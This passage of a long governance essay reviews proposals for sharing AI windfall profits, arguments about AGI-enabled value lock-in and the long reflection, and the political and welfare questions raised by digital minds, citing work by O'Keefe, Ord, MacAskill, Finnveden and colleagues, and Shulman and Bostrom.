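This defence works only while a windfall looks unlikely. At a 50% chance the same promise would cost fifty times as much, and directors would find it much harder to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call the project time-sensitive. They expect American courts to enforce the promise once a firm has signed, as courts often do with pledges to charity. Shareholders would generally have three years from the signing to challenge it.

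Firms might also try to avoid paying. Moving profits to a subsidiary would fail if the clause covered the whole corporate group. Selling the AI to a firm that had not signed would usually be pointless, because the sale price would count as profit. A harder problem is that investors may prefer a rival that has promised nothing, which would put more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying recipients in shares instead of cash and giving new investors a prior claim on profits, but they concede that the project may not be worth pursuing if the bad incentives cannot be avoided.

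The most basic weakness is that the firm might be too powerful to hold to the clause. A firm earning more than 1% of world output could bribe or threaten officials, or outspend everyone in court. One remedy in the report is to give the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. This might make the litigation fairer, but it wouldn't help if the firm could ignore the ruling. The report accepts that the clause depends on the rule of law surviving, and is "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt it, all things considered.

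Governments could tax the windfall instead. They are elected, which makes them more accountable than a private fund, and they are better at collecting money. But *The Windfall Clause*, the conference paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), points out that a clause needs the consent of individual firms rather than political majorities, and that it could send money abroad. A national tax would mostly benefit citizens of the country where the firm is based. For people in other countries, such as Azerbaijan, the main argument for the clause is that it could share the money with them.

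The report sketches three options for who might hand out the money. Experts could fund whatever projects improve welfare most, a Windfall Trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary, or teams could apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. Spending could differ greatly between these options. For example, experts might buy malaria prevention for the poorest countries, while most beneficiaries of a trust might want cash. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest elections, a right to sue and roles for international bodies as ways to make the spending legitimate, but do not choose among them.

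They also mostly don't address who should control advanced AI. A signatory would give away some of its profits but keep all of its authority over the technology. The clause therefore does well on universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity, and it takes advantage of the present uncertainty about who will win. It does almost nothing for conditional stabilisation or the process desiderata, and it leaves open Dafoe's question about who is entitled to make which decisions.

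### From profits to shares

No major AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's 2019 "capped-profit" structure, which the report cites as a precedent. First-round investors could earn at most a hundred times their investment, and any excess would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, as Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* explained in 2023, before the company restructured. The cap depended on how much investors had put in and was not linked to world output. By 2023, three of the report's six authors held senior governance posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so these companies almost certainly knew about the idea.

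Others continued to develop the windfall clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis, warns that competition law may be an obstacle and advises developers not to champion the clause loudly or urge others to sign. That advice is awkward for a scheme meant to earn firms goodwill and establish an industry norm. In the Foresight Institute's recorded talk *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova presents a project to build the trust described in the 2020 report. The trust's assets would belong to all of humanity, and it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, to raise the minimum income over time. Its governance and method of distribution were still to be worked out.

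The reasons for sharing have changed too. Bostrom and colleagues wanted to compensate people for risk. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that generative AI owes its value partly to the centuries of human work in its training data, so a payment looks more like a debt than a gift. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that "sharing" can leave poorer countries dependent on the donor firms and states. They point to agreements on genetic resources, under which countries that supply research samples usually don't get the resulting medical products. A windfall fund run from California could easily repeat this pattern.

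In 2026 the discussion moved from future profits to company shares. In July, Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that the company was considering handing over these shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% public share of the industry with seats on company boards, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a basic income funded by taxes on AI firms. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа* (Finance.ua), OpenAI's leaders suggested that every leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends to the state government and residents.

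Unlike the clause, a stake has value immediately and doesn't require anyone to define a windfall. But a stake is a fixed share of profit, whereas the clause requires a larger share as profits grow. Even if the firm in the $5 trillion example paid out all its pre-tax profit, a 5% stake would bring in only $250 billion, about half of what the clause requires. A fund on the Alaskan model would also pay only Americans, although people everywhere bear the risk.

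In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. According to AP's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, this would bring the shares dedicated to the "public good" to roughly 20% of the company, and Anthropic would add more if its valuation reaches certain milestones. The 2020 report included a similar option, under which a firm would issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a set level. The fund will be an entity within the company and may give to existing charities or pay "specific populations". Anthropic has not yet said who will choose the recipients, but has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

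## 2020 to 2026: value lock-in and the long reflection

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wanted humanity to deliberately postpone deciding what sort of future to build. His book *The Precipice* (2020) divides the future into three stages. *What is existential security*, a post that collects passages from the book, lists them as reaching existential security, the long reflection and achieving our potential.

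Existential security is a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". Such a catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The risk has to stay low because even small risks add up over many centuries. Ord put the risk for this century at one in six. If it never fell, humanity would have about one chance in 80 million of surviving the next 10,000 years. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to drop to about one in a thousand per century. Ord estimated that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards contribute only about one in 10,000 per century, so nearly all of the reduction would have to come from controlling what people do.

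During the long reflection, people who are safe from these dangers take their time deciding which future to pursue. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the idea, quotes Ord's picture of a humanity "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". In the last stage, people carry out their decision, which might include settling other star systems.

The idea is older than the book. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had told the 80,000 Hours podcast that perhaps ten billion people might spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is like seven hours in an eighty-year life. A passage quoted in Hanson's *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) gives other suggestions, from a few centuries to millions of years. *Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection posted on the day Ord's book came out, found very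 few public sources on the idea, and in one of them how to implement it was still an open question.

The middle stage gives people who design institutions something to aim at even if they can't agree on the best future. They need an arrangement that keeps the risks low, stops anyone from taking irreversible steps early, lets people argue freely, and includes a way to decide when the argument is over. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition had a machine predict where such an argument would end, whereas Ord wanted people to hold the argument themselves. His proposal also eases a conflict in Dafoe's agenda between fixing principles early and learning better ones later, because at first people would fix only the conditions for learning. But those conditions are also political choices, and somebody would have to impose them on people who want to move faster.

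### How AGI could make values last

The long reflection is pointless if value lock-in happens first. Value lock-in means that one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody can change it. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. Karnofsky (2021) admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for this was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. He could link only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

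The missing report, *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), came a year later. The full text, hosted by the research organisation Forethought (2023), is mainly about whether lock-in is feasible, and much less about whether it is likely. *AGI and Lock-In* assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, then argues in three steps.

The argument starts with how an institution could preserve its founders' values. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created, and they didn't write down enough of their views to settle it. A digital mind could keep answering such questions, whether it is a copy of a human brain or an AI that has studied the founders' wishes at length. Computers can also store that mind almost without error. Suppose each copy of a file has a one in a thousand chance of a random error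 at a given point. If a computer compares three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would also keep copies on different continents, where no single earthquake could destroy them all.

Next, the institution has to stay loyal to the values. States today rely on officials and soldiers who have desires of their own. AGI could replace them, but its builders would first have to solve the alignment problem of making an AI pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easy version of this problem. The AI would not need more than human-level ability, and because a dominant institution could ban competing systems, its own could be slow and expensive to check.

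Even a loyal AI might change its goals as it learns about the world, so the institution could keep the original version in storage. If a dispute arose, such as whether a new voting technology is compatible with democracy, it could start several fresh copies, give each the relevant information in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument reliably turned its AIs against the founding values, the institution could keep them away from the argument or halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions that keep thinking hard about ethics might all end up with much the same values. In that case, an institution could lock in values of its choice only by refusing to do such thinking.

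The last step is to survive disruption. An AI civilisation with copies everywhere and energy sources that don't need sunlight could outlast the kind of asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs. For human opponents, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". In the extreme case, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching 7.6 billion people would cost about $670 trillion a year, more than eight times world output in 2017. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 each decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion after twenty years, and at the fastest it would be about $2 trillion after ten. Finnveden and colleagues think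 much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space to found a rival.

The premises about storing values and keeping AIs loyal are technical. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage but less sure about loyalty, because they cannot rule out every way goals might drift. Resistance to disruption is technical where it concerns asteroids and surveillance, but the dominance it assumes is political. Their condition that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself is also political. Given all this, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens.

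### Would anyone want to?

The worry about lock-in, unlike the argument that lock-in is feasible, also depends on the political premise that somebody will want it. MacAskill gave historical evidence for this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and quotes the passage again in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people, and Pol Pot abolished religion in Cambodia. MacAskill concludes that rulers often try to entrench an ideology by eliminating its competitors.

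The examples are good evidence that some rulers wanted to lock in their values, but much weaker evidence that they could. Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass only a few years after Mary had made it compulsory, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The examples also can't show how common the motive is, because MacAskill chose cases of persecution and left out rulers who tolerated their rivals or gave up power. However, the failures fit the argument about AGI quite well. Mary died and her successor disagreed with her, and foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, but an undying AI with no foreign rivals would face neither problem.

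Scholars disagree about how much the deaths of rulers matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, in which the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if people didn't age. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right. Most dictators may lose power before they die of old age, but the death of one who is still in power can change a great deal.

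### Can humanity reflect first and decide later?

Critics of the long reflection mostly accept that lock-in would be dangerous, but they doubt that a long reflection is possible or would be any better. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker objected that Ord's stages cannot happen in the order Ord proposed. To end the risk of nuclear war, for instance, the world might need a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create one is the kind of question that people are supposed to leave for the reflection. MacAskill had also imagined that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether humans should redesign themselves is another such question.

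A defender of Ord can answer that early choices needn't be final, since a treaty can have an expiry date. Stocker doubts that this covers the important cases. He thinks people may be able to repair environmental damage, but not undo a change in human nature or certain political reforms. His objection rules out a reflection that starts from neutral ground. But the starting point wouldn't necessarily determine the conclusions, just as a country's first constitution doesn't determine all its later laws.

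His other practical worry is that someone would break the truce. About 500 generations would have to give up gains for people at least as remote from them as the builders of the pyramids. A group that expects an enormous reward for reaching the galaxy first has a reason to leave early, and others who foresee this have a reason to leave even earlier. Stocker says that if everyone knew this, the chance of finishing the reflection would be zero. That is too strong, because a group gains from breaking the truce only if nobody can stop or punish it. But small risks add up here too. Suppose 100 groups could launch, and each has a 99.9% chance of holding back for a century. The chance that all hold back is 90% for one century and about one in 22,000 for a hundred centuries. Stocker concludes that the reflection would need authoritarian institutions to protect it.

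He considers one way out, making the reflection short. By the estimates he uses, all the thinking that humans have ever done amounts to about 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second. If computation can answer moral questions, the answers might take days, and most of the temptation to defect would disappear. Stocker replies that people would have to build the machine first and could make an irreversible mistake in the meantime. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a later essay, is more pessimistic about that period. It argues that humans aren't ready to build powerful AI at all, because they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail.

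Stocker also doubts that there is an answer to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks that some good things exclude others. Athens had broad political participation and Sparta had military discipline, and no city could have had both in full. This is a strong objection to a reflection that has to end with one plan for everybody, but a weaker one if different communities can end up living by different values. In a very rich world, each community might have to give up little to allow this, as Bostrom and colleagues argued under the name of epsilon-magnanimity.

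Hanson, the economist whose growth estimates Bostrom and colleagues had used, objected to the pause itself. He argued that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many small choices that add up over a few decades, so a government can't simply forbid it. No one voted to arrange cities around the car, for example, but undoing it would now be very expensive. To prevent all such change for centuries, a world government would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could keep it going forever.

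Workable rules have to forbid some changes that could be undone, because undoing them would be too difficult, and someone has to decide how much difficulty is too much. Rules that forbade only changes nobody could undo, whatever the effort or resources, would leave most of ordinary life alone. They would also protect very little, because almost nothing short of extinction is that permanent.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique of the version in MacAskill's book, adds that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and make moral progress. Stocker made a related point about Aristotle, who defended slavery while living in a society that depended on it. Philosophers whose comfortable lives depend on a global pause might be just as slow to notice its flaws.

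### The guard and the jailer

Together, these objections lead to a paradox. Whoever protects the reflection must be able to stop people from building world-destroying weapons and from leaving for space without permission. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution would need those same powers to lock in its own values.

Finnveden and colleagues saw this and thought it could do good as well as harm. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. It might even have to be, because a society that can change anything can also abolish elections. On this view, the way to prevent lock-in is to make only the means of correction permanent.

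The founders must still decide which sources of change to approve and how the arrangement can be ended. If ending the reflection takes 90% of the vote, any group with more than 10% can prolong it indefinitely, which is what Hanson fears. If a bare majority is enough, the majority can stop the debate as soon as it has a favourite. No threshold removes both dangers. Founders could set a high threshold for settling the galaxy and a low one for dismissing the guards, but the guards would still have to obey when dismissed.

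People might also find it hard to tell early on which kind of institution they are living under. Finnveden and colleagues expect stability to grow gradually. A dominant group might at first secure itself for only a few decades, then for a few centuries, becoming surer of its values over time. If all of humanity takes part in the decisions, this process looks like the long reflection. A small clique could follow the same path and would have a strong incentive to describe it the same way.

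### From lock-in to path-dependence

In August 2025 Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill, some written with Fin Moorhouse. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* outlines the series' argument that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as making sure it survives. The series also argues that the best futures are a narrow target humanity could easily miss, but that people this century can predictably improve the odds.

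Many longtermists had treated extinction as a special case because they thought the effects of other events would fade over time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that extinction differs less from other events than they supposed. If humans died out and most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Taking both chances as one half, the probability that human extinction would leave the region without a civilisation is only a quarter. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than the usual calculation suggests. Anyone who thinks they would be worse is judging the quality of civilisations, and MacAskill sees no reason to do this for aliens but not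 for, say, a world under American or Chinese leadership.

He also finds "lock-in" an awkward term, since it suggests an inescapable state. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course but never do. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. For example, if one country came to dominate the world after superintelligence, it would still matter centuries later which country it had been, even if its government had changed many times.

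Several of his mechanisms go beyond the 2022 paper. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. A future dictator might not need police, because he could design citizens who like him. Free people could do something similar to themselves. A believer, for example, could alter his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. In space, if defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, whoever gets there first may keep it forever. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour the most powerful groups of the day, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

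A ruler could achieve lock-in gradually, without securing his power forever at the first attempt. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to last ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and then secures forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, the government needs to get through only 17 of them to pass a million years, compared with 100,000 if each lasted ten years. With a 90% chance of getting through each period, it has about a one in six chance of getting through all 17. With a 99% chance, it has 84%. The weak point is the assumption that the government can use each period to secure one twice as long. Past rulers have rarely managed that, though MacAskill would say that they lacked the technology.

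He estimates that the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, will shrink by about a third this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from something other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and a reader who doubts that AGI will arrive soon could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

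Ord wanted humanity to reach safety first and then reflect. The series moves some of that reflection earlier. If explosive technological progress could settle who holds power within years or decades, and if the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists, some of the reflection has to happen before humanity is safe. The practical proposals follow from this. For example, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends work on space governance, partly because a country that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources might outgrow all the others without attacking them.

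*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a mostly favourable review, calls the arguments "surprisingly robust" but expects that many of the interventions may have no effect. The reviewer still thinks they would do good on average. The review asks researchers to begin by comparing the problems they could work on, which is reasonable, because a list of ways the future might go permanently wrong doesn't show which of them a small number of people could prevent.

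### Viatopia

MacAskill gave the aim a new name in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026). Viatopia is an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet say what that future would be. He compares this to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know that they should climb to higher ground and look around. He now regards the long reflection, which he and Ord had promoted, as one possible form of viatopia. A society might reach viatopia without a 10,000-year pause, which avoids much of what Hanson and Stocker disliked.

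He contrasts it with two other attitudes. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but he notes that past utopias mostly look horrible to later generations. Protopianism, as the futurist Kevin Kelly called it, means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has some sympathy for this approach, but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive at once, because it gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

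MacAskill describes the waystation using an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, and his provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible, letting better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

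The technological capability and protection from disruption on his list are useful to a society whatever its aims, even if it is aiming at permanent dictatorship. His earlier essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* includes them among the things that make lasting control possible. So the primary goods can't distinguish a viatopia from its opposite, and the distinction depends almost entirely on the conditions for steering. Those are also the hardest to measure, since a government can count its power stations more easily than it can tell whether people are being persuaded by the better arguments.

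MacAskill's definition of viatopia varies. *Why Viatopia is Important*, an essay by another author, quotes a different wording of his, in which viatopia is a state where society "can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". That is a weaker condition than being on track, which by definition makes success probable, because a society that can guide itself may still choose badly. The weaker wording is more useful for governance, since people can check whether a constitution allows mistakes to come to light and lets voters correct them. Checking whether a society is on track requires some knowledge of the destination, which viatopia was supposed to make unnecessary.

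Some economists would question whether anyone needs such a vision. If no company monopolises superintelligence and governments tax harmful side effects, markets might produce a good outcome on their own, leaving the well-defined task of designing competition law and taxes that still work when firms are cleverer than their regulators. But the theorem behind this view guarantees only that perfectly competitive markets leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can meet that condition. If the first owners of the stars can keep them forever, it matters a great deal who they are, and later trade won't settle whether the original division was fair.

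MacAskill left the concrete description of viatopia to later essays. Before the end of January he had published several pieces on institutions, including one on a global convention to govern the arrival of superintelligence and another, with Rose Hadshar, on AGI and world government.

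## 2020 to 2026: proposals for sharing a political order with digital minds

Anyone designing a convention or a world government for the arrival of superintelligence has to decide whether its members include digital minds as well as humans. Digital minds run on computers and may have interests that count morally. Bostrom and colleagues had covered them briefly in their two desiderata on population. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), both at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked what would happen to equal votes, equal welfare payments and the freedom to have children if digital minds had as strong a claim to them as humans. They assumed that a suitably designed AI could be conscious.

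### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism with the "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so that utilitarians seem bound to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom used the term in an early draft, but dropped it as potentially offensive and wrote instead of "super-beneficiaries", beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being.

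They list nine ways in which digital minds might reach this status. Copying, cheaper living and faster thinking matter on most theories of well-being, while other routes depend on the theory. If well-being is pleasure, engineers might correct an imbalance in animal brains, whose worst pains may be stronger than their best pleasures. Evolution may have produced this imbalance because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, and no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. If well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist. If it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, a digital mind might know more and keep more friends for longer. Size could also matter, since it would be a coincidence if minds of exactly human size produced the most well-being for the resources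 they use.

The conclusion is hard to avoid because so many routes lead to it. Someone who thinks that the wish about stars adds nothing to a life can reject that route but still has to deal with the others.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, the companion post to a summary by Mathers and Arb (2022), correctly identified a confusion in the argument. A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual, whereas easy copying only makes digital minds numerous, and a billion ordinary minds needn't include one super-beneficiary. The distinction matters for institutions because elections depend on the number of voters. A super-beneficiary has only one vote but could still have the best claim to a scarce resource.

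### Votes, payments and offspring

Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives citizenship to 1,000 digital minds, and their number doubles every month. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) After 16 months there are about 65.5 million digital citizens, and after 17 months there are 131 million, enough to win any election in which they vote together. After 23 months there are 8.4 billion, about the number of people alive today. Starting with one digital citizen instead of 1,000 delays the majority by only ten months.

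Monthly doubling would need an extraordinary supply of computers. Shulman and Bostrom argue that hardware can expand quickly as long as its output pays for it, but they give no rate. If the number of digital citizens doubled once a year instead, they would become a majority in 17 years, before a human born at the start could vote in most countries.

Speed is another difficulty. Computer hardware might let a digital mind think at least thousands of times faster than a human. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would have 18 years of experience in under a week, and a four-year term of office would seem like 4,000 years. A voting age and a fixed term would therefore mean very different things to digital and human citizens.

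Growth in the number of digital minds would also shrink equal payments. If the world had just enough money to pay every human the guaranteed income of $40,000 that Bostrom and colleagues imagined, and ten times as many digital minds as humans also drew on that fund, each recipient would get about $3,600. A digital mind might live well on this, but many humans could not. Dividing the money by need or benefit would be worse for humans. If, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, the energy for one month of human life could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.

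Humans might also need the payments more than ever by then. If firms keep making digital workers as long as each earns more than it costs to run, wages fall towards that running cost, which may be too low for a human to live on. Unrestricted reproduction makes the shortage permanent, because new claimants can absorb any money the state adds to the fund. Firms might also delete a mind whenever a better version came out. This would produce vast numbers of very short-lived mature minds, each of which could ask for the resources to live longer.

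The conflict arises for anyone who believes in equal votes, equal payments and the freedom to have children, not only for utilitarians, who would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued for not creating such beings, because they would have the stronger claim to resources once they existed. His position is easiest to defend if people have duties only to those who already exist. But on a strict version of that view, nobody has a moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people would reject it.

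Another reply is that humans may put themselves first, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this argument, because people have used similar ones to defend racial supremacy and the abuse of animals. A rule of favouring those closest to us also wouldn't reliably favour humans, because someone may have closer ties to a digital assistant than to a stranger on another continent.

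### Limits on copying and divided votes

Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. Suppose parents could pour garden waste into a machine and take out a baby every few minutes. A state with a welfare system would have to restrict this or go bankrupt. It could make parents deposit enough money to support each child, or issue a limited number of permits. If adults could duplicate themselves, the state might make them share their vote with their duplicates. The same rules would then be fair to digital minds with the same abilities. The test assumes that two minds that function in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

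A deposit would protect the budget, but a rich company could still pay in advance for as many voters as it needed to win an election. Permits limit the number of copies directly, but whoever issues them decides the size of the future electorate, so every party would want to control the issuing office. The state would also have to detect illegal copying inside privately owned computers.

Sharing the vote removes most of the political reason to make copies. In the illustration, the original 1,000 citizens and all their copies would still have 1,000 votes between them after 17 months, and each mind would have 1/131,072 of a vote. This seems fair on the day of copying, when the copies want the same things, but less fair ten years later, when they have led separate lives and disagree. If the state lets each copy earn a full vote over time, it has to limit the number of copies again. The rule also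 does not cover new minds that are not copies of any citizen, and a company that makes such minds has no vote to share with them.

### A reserved share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom favour dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. They compare giving everything to either group with giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times all the wealth in the world today. The 90% figure is a guess, and it is more plausible for people who want comfort than for people who want to be in charge.

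The bargain would be hard to keep, because humans with 0.01% of the wealth and a small minority of the votes would depend on everyone else's goodwill. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. Human security would then depend on whoever designed the first generation of these minds.

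This raises the problem of engineered consent. If a maker builds a mind to approve of an arrangement, its approval is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair. The paper compares this to parents who determine their children's attitudes by editing their genes, and finds two differences. Parents can leave a child's nature alone, whereas programmers have to give a machine some preferences. And an edited child might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the implanted ones, while designers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts. The second difference is not very reassuring, because critics of engineered consent fear the creation of minds that never object to serving.

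Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they don't consider consent a reliable safeguard, because a maker may have engineered the AI to consent. If there is demand for such workers, one unusually compliant mind may also copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

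Makers could use the same methods against human voters. Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of such minds. A loose limit on numbers would not be enough, because the maker needs only enough loyal voters to overcome the winning margin. In the illustration, the digital citizens could overturn a majority of a million after ten months.

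### The *Propositions*

Bostrom and Shulman first drafted the *Propositions* in 2020 and were still revising them in 2023. They offer the list tentatively, as a start towards a framework that humans and digital minds could both accept. On elections, they suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds, which would reduce the incentive to make them. But this penalises minds that had no say in their creation, and it is in some tension with the principle that origin doesn't affect moral status. They answer that two beings can have equal moral status and still need different legal treatment for practical reasons.

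Other proposals concern security. Several groups in society should jointly control any autonomous police or army, so that nobody could use it for a coup. A digital inspector could search a private computer, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search. Rival states could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, though this would fail if one side could hide a flaw in it from the other. The *Propositions* also recommend against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

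Bostrom and Shulman set out several possible minimum shares for humans. Everyone might get a fantastically good life, or one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or existing humanity might control about 10% of all resources. They think the case for a minimum share gets weaker as the share gets larger. A quadrillionth each for eight billion people comes to less than 0.001% of the total, far below 10%. The parties to any bargain would have to choose a figure in this range, and the argument for compromise doesn't determine which.

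The essay *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that some of the claims are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if someone were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic concepts no longer apply. This difficulty is especially serious for elections, because officials must be able to count the voters, and a mind that can split and merge within a day is hard to count.

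A reply to the *Comment*, written on behalf of the two men, describes the list as "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". It says they got bogged down, other priorities came up, and they decided to publish a working outline. This is unusually direct evidence about why a piece of ideal governance research stopped. The reply doesn't mention any objection that had persuaded them to give up.

### Uncertain minds

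How urgent these proposals are depends partly on whether computers can be conscious, and how soon. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people early in 2025, including digital minds and AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The median respondent also thought that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds might together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans.

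Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered the subject important. But they report that a larger survey of AI researchers and the American public also found a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. This agreement makes it seem less likely that the date is a result of who they recruited, though it doesn't show that either group knows what makes a system conscious.

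A state that gave votes to machines that feel nothing might only be giving extra votes to their owners, while one that denied votes to beings that do feel might create a subordinate caste. Most of the experts in the survey expected many digital minds to claim consciousness, or to ask for legal protection or further civil rights. They expected only a minority of unconscious systems to make such claims falsely, but a small share of an enormous population could still be a great many systems, so testimony alone can't settle who should have a vote.

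The population explosion may also never happen. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, points out that the kinds of system that produce consciousness might have little or no commercial value. Firms would then have less reason to make digital minds by the billion, and states would face a much smaller problem. But the overview also notes that some influential AI researchers are trying to improve AI by building in features that certain theories associate with consciousness.

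Bostrom and Shulman partly agreed that the question is premature. They thought it too early to call for government regulation and recommended building a research field first. They expected no noteworthy regulation until AI resembled human personal assistants, but thought early work could influence how people responded when that happened. This is a reasonable argument for doing research now, since states may have little time to think once the number of digital minds starts doubling. It doesn't justify choosing a voting rule now, because nobody knows how alike or independent copies of a digital mind would be.

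### Welfare and legal rights

Most later work is about how people should treat AI systems, or whether an AI should be able to own property, rather than who should be able to vote. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) distinguishes limited legal status, welfare protections and political rights. A society could grant any of these without the others. A child, for example, can own property but cannot vote.

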